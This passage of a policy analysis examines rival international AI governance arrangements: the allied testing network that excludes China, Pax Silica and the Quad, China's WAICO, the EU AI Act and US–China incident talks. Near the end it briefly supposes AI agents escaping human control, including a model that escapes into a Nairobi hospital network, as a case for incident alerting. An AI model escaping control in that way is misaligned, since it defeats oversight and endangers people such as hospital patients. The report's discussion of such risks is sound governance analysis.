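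China had no national institute to send at the time. Its safety network, CnAISDA, appeared three months later, but China remained outside the international group. Biden's officials built the group and wanted it to grow, but they chose partners they trusted with test methods. China's exclusion was therefore not a result of Trump's dislike of regulation. Caution about sharing is reasonable for the hacking tests, but less so for procedures such as how to record a result or how many times to repeat a test.

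The network would be an obvious place to reconcile the Chinese and American ways of testing models for biological and chemical dangers, but China is absent from it. As a result, when American and British testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, they could download the model but shared no standard with the institutions that had examined it in China.

The Trump administration kept the United States in the network but changed its emphasis. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the administration had already done with its own testing centre, and renamed it a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science. Technical cooperation among allies therefore survived the change of president better than the American position at the UN.

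### Washington's groupings

The administration set out its view of international bodies in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The heading of one section is about countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, among them the UN, the OECD group of mostly rich countries and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. The section makes three complaints, but only the last concerns China: that many bodies propose burdensome regulation, that some promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan calls for using America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", which implies that the US would stay in them and argue its case.

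In practice Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica, its initiative with partner countries on AI and chip supply chains. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined later, and all ten countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026.

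In the American statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the ten signatories treat economic security as part of national security and plan to cooperate in enforcing their own policies to keep sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also proposed working groups on five subjects, including the security and resilience of AI. The preamble does not name China, but joint enforcement of controls on chips and chipmaking tools would affect China most. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) describes the signing as a response to growing competition with China.

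Two days after San Francisco, Trump met the leaders of Japan, India and Australia, the other members of the Quad, in Manila. It was their first summit in over two years, according to Mohan's *Quad leaders back $85 mn AI push, Mumbai business forum*. They approved a Quad "SI Accelerator" to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific. Their foreign ministers had announced more than $85 million for this kind of work in Atlanta on 31 October, but did not specify who would pay what or how they would divide the money, according to the Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*. A footnote explained that "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan, which suggests that Trump's allies have been about as reluctant as Beijing to adopt his term.

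The accelerator is meant to spread AI rather than make it safe. Trump told the summit that he wanted the technology "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests", according to Republic World's *Trump Oultines 4 Quad Outcomes*. On Thursday of that week, he discussed joint guardrails with Xi in Shenzhen. ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* suggests that the Quad countries now cooperate on AI largely through Pax Silica, to which all four belong.

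"Values" only loosely describes who belongs to Pax Silica. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are full partners, though both are monarchies in which voters cannot change the government. They have money and energy, and are willing to follow American rules on chips. Washington evidently objects to authoritarian government much more in its main rival, China, than in other countries.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

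China has set up an institution to promote its own vision of AI governance, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance.

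The 29 founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that membership had reached 38 by November and that China was the first to approve the agreement at home. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

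SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gives the fullest account of how WAICO is meant to work. A Council of members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit any other state as an observer, so on paper the United States could become one. WAICO's priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with customers, and support for the UN. They do not include testing frontier models, inspecting laboratories or passing on warnings about incidents.

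SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that 37 of the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Ordinary population and land figures suggest about two-fifths of each, and over 40 per cent of the people in those countries are Chinese. That is still a large share for an organisation a few months old, but most members have no advanced AI of their own. SESEC calls it an open question whether members will shape WAICO or simply adopt Chinese standards. If they adopted China's standard for chatbots, they would also be adopting its political content rules.

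WAICO's relation to the UN is ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape global governance outside the UN system. But the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Beijing now has an organisation that it hosts and can steer, with the UN's support. The United States has voted against the UN's own AI panel.

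Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the first Pax Silica declaration, and its principles go back to 2023. These dates do not support the view, which Xiao attributes to some people in Washington, that WAICO is China's answer to Pax Silica. American chip controls are older than either, so they are a likelier influence on Beijing. WAICO membership does not follow political systems. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal hold competitive elections, and joined because they want training, computing power and a say.

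### What distrust caused and what it did not

In January 2025, US policy changed less towards China than towards global institutions. Biden and Trump both restricted chip exports and held talks with Beijing. But Biden's officials signed the Bletchley Declaration, promoted a UN resolution on AI and endorsed the Blueprint on military AI. Trump's officials refused to sign the Paris summit statement, voted against the UN scientific panel on AI and declined to endorse the A Coruña document. Both administrations distrusted China, so distrust cannot be the main reason for the change.

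In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends free expression on the internet. China has never belonged to the coalition. This withdrawal also suggests that authoritarian influence was not the administration's main worry, since that worry would have been a good reason to stay.

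| Development | Distrust between the two countries | Washington's opposition to global rules |
|---|---|---|
| Testing network without China, 2024 | Main cause | None |
| China declines the military Blueprint, 2024 | Possible cause | None |
| US refusal in Paris, 2025 | Minor | Main cause |
| US vote against the UN panel, 2026 | One of the stated reasons | Probably the main cause |
| US refusal at A Coruña, 2026 | Possible cause | Probably the main cause |
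| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Main cause | Little |

Fear of China and opposition to international rules overlap as causes, because the fear accounts for some of the opposition. An official may oppose a treaty, for example, because they think it would slow American companies and let Chinese ones cheat. The two causes would still need different remedies. Better verification or a warmer relationship with Beijing might bring China into some of the institutes' work, but would probably not have changed the American vote on the UN panel.

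### The countries in between

None of the ten San Francisco signatories appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members, so the camps are separate for now on supply chains and Chinese-led cooperation, but they overlap elsewhere. Kenya belongs to both the institute network and WAICO. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts. India and the United Arab Emirates are in Pax Silica, and in July 2025 they joined China and Russia in a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

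Competition between the camps has benefits for countries that both want to win over. Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have signed up to WAICO, which puts them in line for the training places that Xi promised, and the Quad's $85 million is for the same region. Vietnam or Indonesia, for example, can accept both offers, but gets less help with safety because neither offer includes an independent way to test the models supplied.

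Some middle powers are trying to avoid choosing a side. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. India used its AI summit to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. Fortune (2026) reports that many participants hoped the New Delhi summit would open a path for middle powers, but that some left with mixed feelings after a week that brought plenty of investment and few binding commitments. Middle powers can pool computing power and test models, but hardly any have a frontier developer to regulate.

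The European Union has used the size of its market to regulate American and Chinese AI companies. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. It is one of the few binding rules that cover both countries' laboratories, although a company can avoid it by not selling in the EU.

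The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the Biden administration signed on the first day, though ratification under Trump is unlikely. Parties must protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law when they use AI. China's government could hardly accept those terms without changing how it rules. Whether a country can take part in this treaty therefore depends on its political system, which suits the treaty's purpose but makes it a poor place to negotiate about AI agents that have escaped human control.

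### Do the bilateral talks help or bypass the rest?

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. The dialogue between Bessent and He comes close to that kind of arrangement. Neither government has announced any link between the incident channel and the UN bodies, the institute network or WAICO, and the two trade negotiators who run the talks have no role in any of them.

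A deal between the United States and China has helped bring about a global agreement before. In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together, and a year later nearly every government adopted the Paris agreement. Their deal helped because both governments were already taking part in the UN negotiations and wanted them to succeed. In 2026 a bilateral understanding on AI would have no comparable negotiations to support, since Washington rejects the UN's role and Beijing is investing in an organisation that the United States has not joined.

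Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, expected little from the September summit but thought the talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination later. Such coordination would most likely help others through shared definitions. If American and Chinese officials agreed on what counts as a serious incident, the European AI Office and the testing institutes could use the same threshold without a treaty. Third countries can help in return by hosting meetings. Xiao complains that American and Chinese researchers have fewer chances to work together directly, and suggests venues in other countries where they could disagree openly without risking future visas or exchanges.

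A narrower step would be to decide who else should receive an alert. If a Chinese model escaped into a hospital network in Nairobi, Beijing would, by Bessent's account, be committed to telling Washington. But although Kenya belongs to both the institute network and WAICO, neither appears to have a procedure for alerting it.
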